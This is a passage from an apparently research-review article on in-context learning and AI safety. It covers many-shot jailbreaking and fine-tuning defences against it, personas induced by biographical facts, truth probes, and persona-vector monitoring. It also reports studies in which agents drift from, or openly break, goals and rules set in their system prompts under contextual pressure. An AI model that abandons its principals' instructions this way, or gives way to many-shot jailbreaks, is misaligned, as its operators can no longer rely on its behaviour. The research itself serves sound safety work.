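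To examine training more directly, Arora and colleagues fitted the law to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with and one without Meta's instruction tuning, which includes safety training. The tuned version had lower priors for harmful requests and for three malign personality traits, but with enough examples, the posteriors of all four rose to their maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning "merely modifies the prior" and leaves the model's knowledge of each task unchanged.

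The other parameters in their own fits changed too:

| Behaviour | K, untuned | K, tuned | P₊, untuned | P₊, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite.)

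For harmful requests, tuning lowered the ceiling P₊, the probability the fit predicts with unlimited examples, from 85% to 39%. The corresponding floor in negative log-likelihood rose from 0.17 to 0.94, and raising this floor is one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues say a lasting defence needs. On the personality questions, the ceiling rose instead, so the tuned model became more consistent in whichever character the examples showed.

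K more than doubled for harmful requests and fell by more than half for the traits, which is evidence against the claim that only the prior changed. These changes don't establish which version learns faster, because the rate depends on both K and the ratio of P₊ to P₋, and the tables don't report P₋.

None of these numbers is very reliable. The measured answer to a harmful request was only a fixed opening phrase, so a ceiling of 39% may partly mean that the tuned model tends to open differently. The untuned version also performed worse in long prompts, which could have lowered its ceilings. The drop in the priors has the most support from other work and is consistent with the higher intercepts that Anil and colleagues measured.

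### Whether language models are Bayesian

All of this uses the vocabulary of Bayesian learning, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that language models do not learn in this way. Their test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of a coin. For such data, a Bayesian learner must satisfy

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

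for every k, where Z₁ to Zₙ are the observations so far. The forecast for the next toss has to equal the forecast for a later one. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Suppose a coin has come up heads twice and tails once. A Bayesian learner that started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. If it simulates that toss and treats the result as real, its forecast for the following toss rises to 2/3 after heads or falls to 1/2 after tails. The average of these forecasts, weighted by 60% and 40%, is still 60%. Simulated tosses contain no new information, so they should not change the forecast on average. A model whose forecast shifts on average as it reads its own simulated tosses is not updating by Bayes' theorem.

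Falck and colleagues had six models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continue sequences of this sort. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures became frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients with a symptom and a disease.

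A separate test checked whether uncertainty shrinks at the rate Bayesian inference predicts as observations accumulate. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly. Falck and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on the coin tosses. If so, safety training could make a model less Bayesian as well as changing its priors.

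Small error rates add up over long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations fairly short for this reason and removed outliers. They also point out that their small, artificial datasets differ from ordinary uses of language models.

Arora and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one Falck and colleagues reject. They say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. They argue that a model could behave in an approximately Bayesian way even if it cannot reason exactly about everything in its training data.

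The two groups also measured different things. The martingale test examines how a model continues from its own output. The scaling law describes the average probability of a given answer after examples that someone else supplied, and this average could follow the law even in a model that fails the test. But the failures do weaken the Bayesian interpretation of the law's parameters. If the model isn't Bayesian, its "prior" is only a number chosen to fit the curve, and a calculation like the 66 shots above is only as reliable as the curve's past forecasts.

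The Bayesian account also predicts which examples should matter. Answering a harmless question fits "comply with everything" and "refuse only harmful requests" equally well, so, like "France → Paris" in the earlier example, it should not shift the balance between the two. Complying with a harmful request fits only the first. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) describes experiments that varied the number of each kind of example separately. The two kinds were not interchangeable, so the total number of compliant answers is not all that matters. This agrees with the Bayesian prediction, though many other accounts would also predict it.

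### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

The claim that safety training leaves the exponent unchanged rests largely on Anthropic's 2023 models. Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025 with the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained their starting model against many-shot jailbreaking, but it still followed a power law.

The researchers fine-tuned all the model's layers on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts full of harmful or insulting answers, followed by a proper final answer for the model to learn. Others were ordinary conversations. The researchers also included a few number puzzles that require learning from examples, so that the model would keep this ability.

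Ackerman and Panickssery define the slope as the change in the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token each time the number of shots doubles. For insults, it went from −0.013 before fine-tuning to +0.001 afterwards, so further examples no longer made insults more likely. After fine-tuning, the slope was slightly positive on two of three sets of harmful requests but still −0.011 on the third. They project that harmful answers to the third set would return at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, four times the limit in their experiments.

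Fine-tuning did not harm the model's ability to learn from examples on the one artificial task the researchers tested. They gave the model strings of ones and zeros, each paired with a string of the words "evens" and "odds", and no instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, it did as well after fine-tuning as before. Anil and colleagues had warned that protection against many-shot jailbreaking might damage in-context learning in general.

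Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data, which included prompts with imitation labels for the user and the assistant. They report that without such prompts, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful answers and 65 of insults, and tested on no more than 48, so their model had been trained on prompts as long as any in the test.

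They acknowledge that the curve might start to fall again beyond 48 shots, but note that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope with hundreds of shots. However, the models in that study had not gone through the new fine-tuning, so their curves are weak evidence of what happens after it.

A flat curve over such a short range doesn't even show that the rate of learning has changed. In the worked example, lowering the prior from 1% to 0.01% with K fixed at 0.1 reduces the posterior at 48 shots from 22% to 0.3%. The curve with the lower prior would look flat up to that point, although each example still multiplies the odds by the same amount, and would begin to rise noticeably at around 100 shots. If the fine-tuned Llama resisted several hundred examples as well as it resisted 48, a lower prior would be a much less likely explanation.

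## Personas and goals picked up from context

Safety training targets behaviour that developers can describe in advance, such as harmful answers. But a prompt can also change who a model claims to be or which goal it works towards, even if the prompt's examples don't show the resulting behaviour. Researchers have measured these changes by asking the model who it is, reading its activations and recording what it does over a long task. A model can change on only one of these measures, so evidence about its stated identity can't replace evidence about its goals.

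### Thirty-two facts about a historical figure

In the many-shot tests of malevolent personality traits, the examples displayed the trait itself. A model can also pick up a persona less directly, from biographical facts that are each harmless on their own. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), put questions and answers about Hitler's life into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After 5 to 10 such facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53.

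*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method with 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The prompt contained up to 32 facts in the first person but never named the persona. The researchers then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. They asked each question five times, and a second language model judged whether the answers fitted the persona. They also asked open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and the answers were rated from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

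| What the model received | Answers that fit the identity | Worldview score |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 facts | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 facts | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 facts | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 facts | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| System prompt describing the persona | 100% | 59.0 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 98.4% | 86.8 |

Few of the personas were close to the average of 50.4%. For the more famous ones, 80 to 100% of the answers fitted the identity, while some obscure ones stayed at zero. This variation may also explain why the average rises much more slowly than it did for Hitler, where half of the answers claimed the identity at about six facts. If the model switches abruptly for each persona, but at a different number of facts, the average will rise gradually.

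The variation between figures suggests that the model recognises a person from its pretraining data, much as it recognises a familiar task. It can't recognise someone who barely appears in that data. The comparison with the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) therefore needs some care, because the system prompt gave the persona's identity, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge, whereas the model had to infer who was speaking from the facts.

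These results don't show whether model size matters. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 8B, and with a system prompt or fine-tuning it adopted the personas almost as reliably as Llama did. But Qwen is from a different model family and developer, and they report adoption rates for facts in the prompt only for Llama.

### Truth probes under a persona

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that answers as Darwin also processes statements about the world as Darwin would have. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones. A high score means that the activations resemble those for true statements.

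The main comparison is between two kinds of falsehood. One kind consists of claims that the figure would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that light travels through a luminiferous aether. The other kind consists of claims on similar topics that the figure would have known to be false. All of them are false today, so if the persona had no effect on how the model represents truth, both kinds should respond to it in the same way. The researchers measured the difference as

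G = (B₃₂ − B₀) − (F₃₂ − F₀)

where B is the average probe score of the falsehoods the figure believed, F is that of the others, and the subscript is the number of facts in the prompt.

In layer 30, B fell by 0.50 and F by 1.38, so G was 0.88. Scores for statements that were true both then and now fell even further, by 1.84. The old beliefs' scores only fell less than those of other falsehoods, so a positive G doesn't mean that the model came to represent the old beliefs as true.

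Layer 30 is also a poor place to take the measurement. The researchers trained the probe on plain text, and it did no better than chance in that part of the model when they presented true and false statements in Llama's chat format. The probe did work in layer 56, where the shift was small but consistent, with G at 0.46 and positive for all 15 personas.

Sturgeon and colleagues used probes to score statements on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Fine-tuning on a persona's answers raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, while fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which makes a model misaligned on many unrelated topics, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28. Because the same kind of probe measured both shifts, the larger one suggests that the smaller one wasn't just due to an insensitive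 probe.

The models also gave up their personas' beliefs easily. The researchers had a model assert a false belief in character and then told it that many experts disagreed. After fine-tuning on the persona, Llama defended 14.2% of these beliefs and 64.9% of true statements from the same era. It often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak as the historical figure. When it had only facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it defended the false beliefs even less often.

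The evidence is weaker for facts in the prompt than for the other methods, because with 32 facts, about half of the answers didn't fit the persona at all. An average over all 15 personas therefore includes some that the model never adopted. In layer 30, G was largest for an unnamed radio engineer of the 1930s and tied for smallest for Richard Nixon, so it doesn't seem to depend on how famous the persona is.

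Sturgeon and colleagues write that facts about other people did not reproduce the effect in their control experiments. But on Llama, a random mixture of facts from the other 14 personas gave a G of 0.67, three quarters of the original 0.88, and facts from an encyclopedia gave about 0.35. Much of the shift in Llama may come from reading biographies of people from the past, whoever they are. On Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right persona produced a positive G.

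### Conversations that reverse a probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got a very different result with Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the model's own answer. For each, they recorded the activations at the answer token and trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised its scores as a margin:

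M = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, qᵢ a question, aᵢ⁺ its factual answer and aᵢ⁻ the other one. If the factual answer to a single question scores 2 and the other −1, M is 3. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, M is −2, and the probe now rates the false answer as the more factual.

Their first probe failed a simple test. The margin became negative when they told the 27-billion-weight Gemma that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe may have tracked which answer the situation called for, since in ordinary prompts that is also the true answer. They therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, with labels based on the actual facts, and used it for the main experiments.

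Next they replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Each conversation made the margin negative for questions about its topic, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The table shows how often the model's answers were correct.

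| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

On the consciousness questions, the answers counted as correct include denying that the model has conscious experiences, which is contested. The chakra questions avoid this problem and showed a larger effect. Accuracy also fell on identity questions, including whether the model is a large language model, which suggests that its stated identity and its claims about chakras changed together.

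Several further tests support the idea that the model was playing a role. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story changed the margin much less, even when it was about a language model that becomes conscious. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras brought the margin part of the way back. The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so they don't depend on another model's wording.

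This kind of change could also disrupt steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues found a vector that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Adding the same vector after the chakra conversation made Gemma more likely to answer "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still worked as intended.

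### Three sizes of one model

The Gemma experiments include the clearest size comparison in this area, because the models belong to one family. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations on versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. The margin for questions about the topic hardly changed in the 4-billion model. It became negative by the end in the 12-billion model and changed somewhat more in the 27-billion model.

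They read this as a sign that larger models change their representations more, but caution that the smallest model may be worse at processing a long context. These explanations are hard to separate because a model that can't follow a conversation won't take on a role from it, and the ability to follow a conversation improves with size. If the 4-billion-parameter model is stable only because it can't follow the conversation, its stability is not much of a safety feature.

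Three sizes and two conversations are also too few to establish a trend. In Krishna Kumar's flipped-label test, the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 resisted misleading examples better than the 1-billion and 12-billion versions, so a comparison that starts at 4 billion could show a steady increase that would not appear if smaller models were included.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies use probes for truth, but one found that a change of role barely moved the probes' scores, and the other found that it reversed them. The results most likely differ because of what the contexts were about. The facts in the persona prompts were about a person's life, while the test statements were about science, history and the general beliefs of the time. The chakra conversation contained direct arguments for the claims that the researchers later tested. Gemma's representations of general facts also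 stayed stable, so both studies may show that a context mainly changes how a model represents the topics it covers.

The probes also read different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of a statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues probed an answer that appeared to be the model's own. A model in the role of Darwin could represent "yes" as the right thing for Darwin to say about the aether and still represent the user's statement about it as false. The difference in tokens can't be the whole explanation, however, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the assistant's turn.

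Differences between the models could also matter. The 70-billion-weight Llama changed its representations much less than the 27-billion-weight Gemma, so larger models don't always change more. But the two models come from different families and were tested with different prompts and probes, so this is only weak evidence against a size effect within one family. To test whether the models themselves differ, one could give Llama a conversation in which Darwin argues for the aether, then read the activations both at a user's statement about the aether and at the model's answer.

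There is less disagreement about interpretation. The Gemma team attributes the reversals to role-playing and doubts that they reflect a lasting change in what the model knows. This is consistent with Llama's behavior, since it easily withdrew a persona's claims when challenged. A role can still cause harm while it lasts, because users receive the model's answers, not its underlying representation.

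### Agents that lose sight of their goal

Neither study gave the model a long task. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search function or a trading system. Its earlier actions stay in the context and can influence later ones much as shots do. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, which is how far agents depart from the goal in their system prompt.

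The agent managed an investment fund in a simulated stock market, with one quarter of trading per step. Its goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. These goals were incompatible because the stocks with low emissions grew slowly. In one setting, the agent received news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, but no instruction to change goals. In another, it had instructions in its system prompt to pursue profit until the fund reached 5 billion dollars and then switch to reducing emissions.

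The researchers compared the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, s, with the corresponding share in a run without pressure or a temporary goal, s₀:

D = max(0, s₀ − s)

If an agent normally invests 80% of the budget in line with its goal but only 60% under pressure, D is 0.2. A second score measured drift through inaction, where the agent failed to sell stocks left over from the temporary goal.

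All four models kept to their goal fairly well under pressure when the system prompt stressed that it was their only goal. With a plainer prompt and profit as the goal, the models that the researchers consider more capable drifted further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The messages that caused the most drift appealed to helpfulness, so the stronger models may have given more weight to the people in the emails.

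The models ranked differently when the agents had to switch goals. The temporary phase lasted from 2 to 64 steps, or about 2,900 to 91,000 tokens on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments that counted as drift in any of 240 runs, and showed only slight drift through inaction under the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted the most, and its drift was substantial after just 16 steps. GPT-4o drifted less than GPT-4o mini, but at the two longest phase lengths with no added pressure, it drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

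The results include two pairs of related models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In both pairs, the more capable model drifted less after a change of goal but more under pressure with the plain prompt. This counts against the idea that larger models always follow their context more, and also against the idea that they always follow it less. But the companies don't publish the sizes of these models, and training could account for the differences within each pair.

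### Copying earlier actions

To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt doesn't explain the original drift. Kim and colleagues had found that the length of a many-shot prompt mattered more than its content, but here length alone had little effect.

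Next, they kept the user's messages but replaced all of the agent's own actions with random text. Drift rose with the number of random examples, which suggests that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier responses. But the test doesn't isolate a change of goal, because an agent that copies random text never uses its trading tools, and the scoring counts this as maximal drift. Most of the correlations with drift in the original task weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

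They also let two of the models continue each other's work. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a temporary phase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's actions, it began to make investments that counted as drift. Most individual differences weren't significant, but later work found a larger effect of this kind.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with models released in 2025. Their score covers the whole portfolio at a given step:

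Dₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 (Bₛ − Bₘ) / B

where Bₛ is the amount invested in line with the goal, Bₘ the amount invested against it and B the total. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share invested against the goal. An agent can therefore return to zero by selling the wrong stocks, which the earlier cumulative score did not allow.

Over 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions, every newer model kept to the goal of maximising profit, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted over 30 steps, and continued for 10 more. GPT-4o mini used about 30,000 tokens for 32 steps in the earlier study, so the record they inherited was probably about as long.

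Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal after the takeover. The portfolio they inherited already contained the wrong stocks, so they were not responsible for any drift measured at the start, but they then added to it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they act usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully.

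A model's stated goal therefore did not reliably predict what it did. In the earlier study, the goals agents named at the end mostly matched their investments. In the newer one, many models recognised that the temporary phase had ended and bought the right stocks from then on, but kept the wrong ones they already owned. After GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step temporary phase and ten further steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

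Confusion about the instructions may explain some of this. GPT-5 mini often failed to correct the portfolio when the system prompt did not say that existing holdings counted towards the budget, but succeeded when it did. Making this explicit helped most of the other models only slightly or not at all.

The researchers also changed the goal in the system prompt and had each model continue from its own earlier actions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version with reasoning usually succeeded. Reasoning is the main difference between the two. Results across developers are harder to connect with size, since Qwen3-235B also failed while GPT-5 mini succeeded.

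Reasoning didn't help everywhere. In Menon and colleagues' second task, an agent decides the order of patients in an emergency department. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was one of two newer models that drifted there under pressure from the start. But most models recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini than they had in the trading task, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. This task's decisions were simpler, which may have made it easier to see what the goal required.

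### Drift towards trained values

In the emergency department task, the agent's goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the most severe cases first. Many people would say that an agent that drifts in this task is doing the right thing. Goal drift therefore measures disobedience to the system prompt, and whether it is harmful depends on the goal.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this dependence by having agents complete 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. The researchers then reversed the rule and the comments to see whether the agents drifted as easily in the other direction.

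Resistance to drift in one task usually didn't carry over to another. GPT-5 mini resisted both the pressure and the inherited drift in the trading task. But when the rule put efficiency first and the comments argued for security, it went from no violations at the start to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. It showed little drift when the rule put security first.

A many-shot jailbreak has to overcome safety training, but the context here seems to have pushed the models in the same direction as that training. Comments in favour of privacy also made GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 break a rule that required them to share raw user data. The third model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, drifted the other way, exporting personal data without anonymising it despite a rule to protect it. Because the three models come from different companies, comparing them can't show whether size mattered.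 Saebo and colleagues suspect that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker safety training but did not test this.

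## Predicting a behaviour shift from a model's internal activations

Researchers can measure goal drift only after an agent has acted. A forecast would be more useful, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes an equation that predicts how many examples it takes for a model to adopt a new persona, and how much steering changes that number. The equation is based on the idea that examples and steering both change the weight a model gives to a concept, such as a psychopathic persona.

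### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

The account sets a target persona against everything that does not fit it. As in the Bayesian scaling law, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the evidence from the examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(evidence ratio)

Steering changes the first term on the right. The researchers add a vector d, multiplied by a strength m, to the residual stream. They assume that the model represents the persona linearly, so that a weighted sum of the activations gives the persona's log-odds. Adding m·d then shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt contains. Changing the model's prior odds would also shift the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, which is why the researchers describe steering as a change of prior.

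If every example were worth the same, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples N. Anil and colleagues had found that further examples have less and less effect, so the researchers let the nth example add A·n^(−α) to the log-odds. The sum over N examples is roughly γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α). The complete equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. If α is 0.5, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first.

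The equation predicts that steering has an additive effect on the log-odds, and experiments can test this. But we can't conclude from the equation that steering changes a prior, because a bias that enters just before the answer, after the model has weighed all the examples, would also add a constant to the log-odds.

### Why a steady rise looks like a sudden turn

In the earlier example of safety training, the harmful behaviour had a prior of 1%, and ten examples doubled its odds. With α equal to zero, each example therefore adds (ln 2)/10, or about 0.069, to the log-odds. The table shows the effect of adding more examples, with and without steering that lowers the log-odds by 2.

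| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | −6.6 | 0.14% |
| 32 | −2.4 | 8.5% | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| 64 | −0.2 | 46% | −2.2 | 10% |
| 96 | 2.1 | 89% | 0.1 | 51% |
| 128 | 4.3 | 98.6% | 2.3 | 91% |

Each example raises the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect on the probability p varies. A small step in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times the size of the step. At a probability of 1%, one more example adds only 0.07 percentage points. At 50%, it adds 1.7 points, about 25 times as much. Someone who watches only the answers will therefore see little change for a long time and then a rapid one.

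The turning point is where the log-odds reach zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This is about 66 examples without steering and about 95 with it. The delay is 2/0.069, or 29 examples, for any starting prior.

That last property holds only when α is zero. If α is 0.5 instead, and γ is set so that the unsteered model still turns at 66 examples, the same steering moves the turning point to about 137, a delay of about 70 examples. The delay is longer because later examples carry less evidence, so the model needs more of them to offset the steering.

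The shift is also less abrupt than the word "sudden" suggests. In the first case, going from 10% to 90% takes about 63 examples, nearly as many as it takes to reach the turning point. The shift looks steeper on the logarithmic axis that many-shot studies normally use, where it covers only one and a half doublings of the number of examples.

### Five personas and up to 128 examples

The researchers fitted the equation to five sets of questions. Three test for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two test for moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 statements, and the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would make each one. The persona's answer is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't count as adopting the persona.

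To make a steering vector, they recorded activations after answers that fit the persona and after answers that don't, and took the difference between the two averages. They added the vector only at the layer where it worked best. They tested 25 values for the number of examples, from 0 to 128. For each combination of number of examples and steering strength, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts. This gave 725 averages for each model and persona, to which they fitted the equation's four constants, a, b, γ and α.

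The next table gives the correlation between the equation's predictions and the measured values on data left out of the fit.

| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.98 | – |

The equation also did well on the flipped-label task with financial news, where the correlation was 0.96. It did less well on traits that a model is likely to show anyway, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

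A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for an equation with four constants, but part of it is easy to obtain. Once a model has taken on a persona, the persona's probability stays near 1 however many examples follow, so a formula that gets the two flat ends right will correlate well with the data even if it misplaces the middle. The researchers reduced the weight of the long plateaus in the fit to account for this. Predicting the turning points is a harder test, and the equation also did well on it, though somewhat less well on Qwen.

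### What the equation predicted in advance

The researchers tested whether the equation could forecast behaviour at new steering strengths, but not at longer prompt lengths. In each round of testing, they held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the equation to the rest. The equation predicted how a model would behave at the held-out strengths, which supports additivity. But every round included prompts of all lengths, up to 128 examples, so the researchers never tested whether the equation could predict the effect of 128 examples from the first ten. A developer worried about many-shot jailbreaks would need that prediction. Arora and colleagues did test their own law in a similar way, with small transformers.

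The equation also extrapolates differently from the power law it borrows from. When p is close to 1, the negative log-likelihood roughly equals the odds against the answer. A power law with a floor of zero then implies log-odds that grow with the logarithm of N, whereas in this equation they grow with N^(1−α), which is much faster for long prompts. It is hard to tell the two apart using data up to 128 examples, because most of the curves are already close to their ceiling by then.

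The equation predicts averages over 100 prompts, and the researchers say it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes that happen at different points in different prompts, as it may have done for the historical personas. An accurate curve for the average would then be a poor guide to when behaviour will shift in a particular conversation.

For Llama, steering had a regular effect on the log-odds only at strengths between −3 and 3 for the three malevolent traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. Outside these ranges, the model's answers moved towards an even chance of either answer, even after many examples. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

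Lampinen and colleagues found that their steering vector had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras, which is a harder problem for the idea of a constant shift. The constant a in the equation would have to change sign partway through a context. The effect reversed even though they had included opposite-day prompts in the vector's data to make it less dependent on context. The persona experiments used uniform lists of short questions, and additivity may hold there but not in an open conversation.

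A side experiment in *Belief Dynamics* is consistent with this. The researchers computed new steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. After a single example, the new vector pointed in a noticeably different direction from the original, and it steered the model less when scaled to the original's length. The researchers have no explanation for this, but the result suggests that the direction separating the persona's answers from the others changes somewhat after a model reads examples.

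Finally, these predictions are based on the number of examples and the steering strength, both of which the experimenter chooses, and don't require reading the model's activations. This is fine for a prompt of 64 identical exchanges, but an ordinary conversation has no set of examples to count, so a forecast has to come from the text or the activations.

### Reading a persona from activations

Persona vectors are one way to take such a reading. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out the procedure. For each trait, there are five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, 200 answers in all. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

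v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

where each activation is itself an average over the tokens of an answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language, and monitoring is one of its uses.

To monitor a trait, one takes an activation h and measures how far it extends in the direction of v:

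s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

When this score is taken at the last token of a prompt, it is available before the reply begins. But a high score could mean either that the model has detected the trait in the prompt or that its reply will show the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested the first possibility. A language model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of strength, and the persona scores rose roughly in line with the level. The vectors therefore pick up graded instructions, but this test doesn't show that the replies would have differed to the same degree.

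In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a model's behaviour after reading its activations. They represented the model's general persona with a single direction, which runs from the average of 275 roles (ghost, bard, consultant and so on) to the default assistant. In the first turn of a conversation, they gave the model one of these roles and a harmless question to answer, and recorded its position along the axis. In the second turn, they asked it a harmful question. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 first turns, on three models with 27 to 70 billion weights.

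The correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so the reading accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful replies. Far from that end, the rate of harmful replies depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally unlike an assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis is therefore more useful for identifying conversations that are probably safe than for identifying dangerous ones. A vector for a specific trait might separate the angel from the demon.

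These roles came from system prompts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how a reading would develop over dozens of examples. Another result from Lu and colleagues suggests that it might develop differently. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, whereas in the belief-dynamics equation every example makes a lasting contribution.

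Lu and colleagues obtained those percentages from the text of the messages alone, using a small separate model to turn each message into a vector. Any forecast from activations should therefore be compared with one from text, since reading the activations is worthwhile only if it improves the forecast.

### Following a story sentence by sentence

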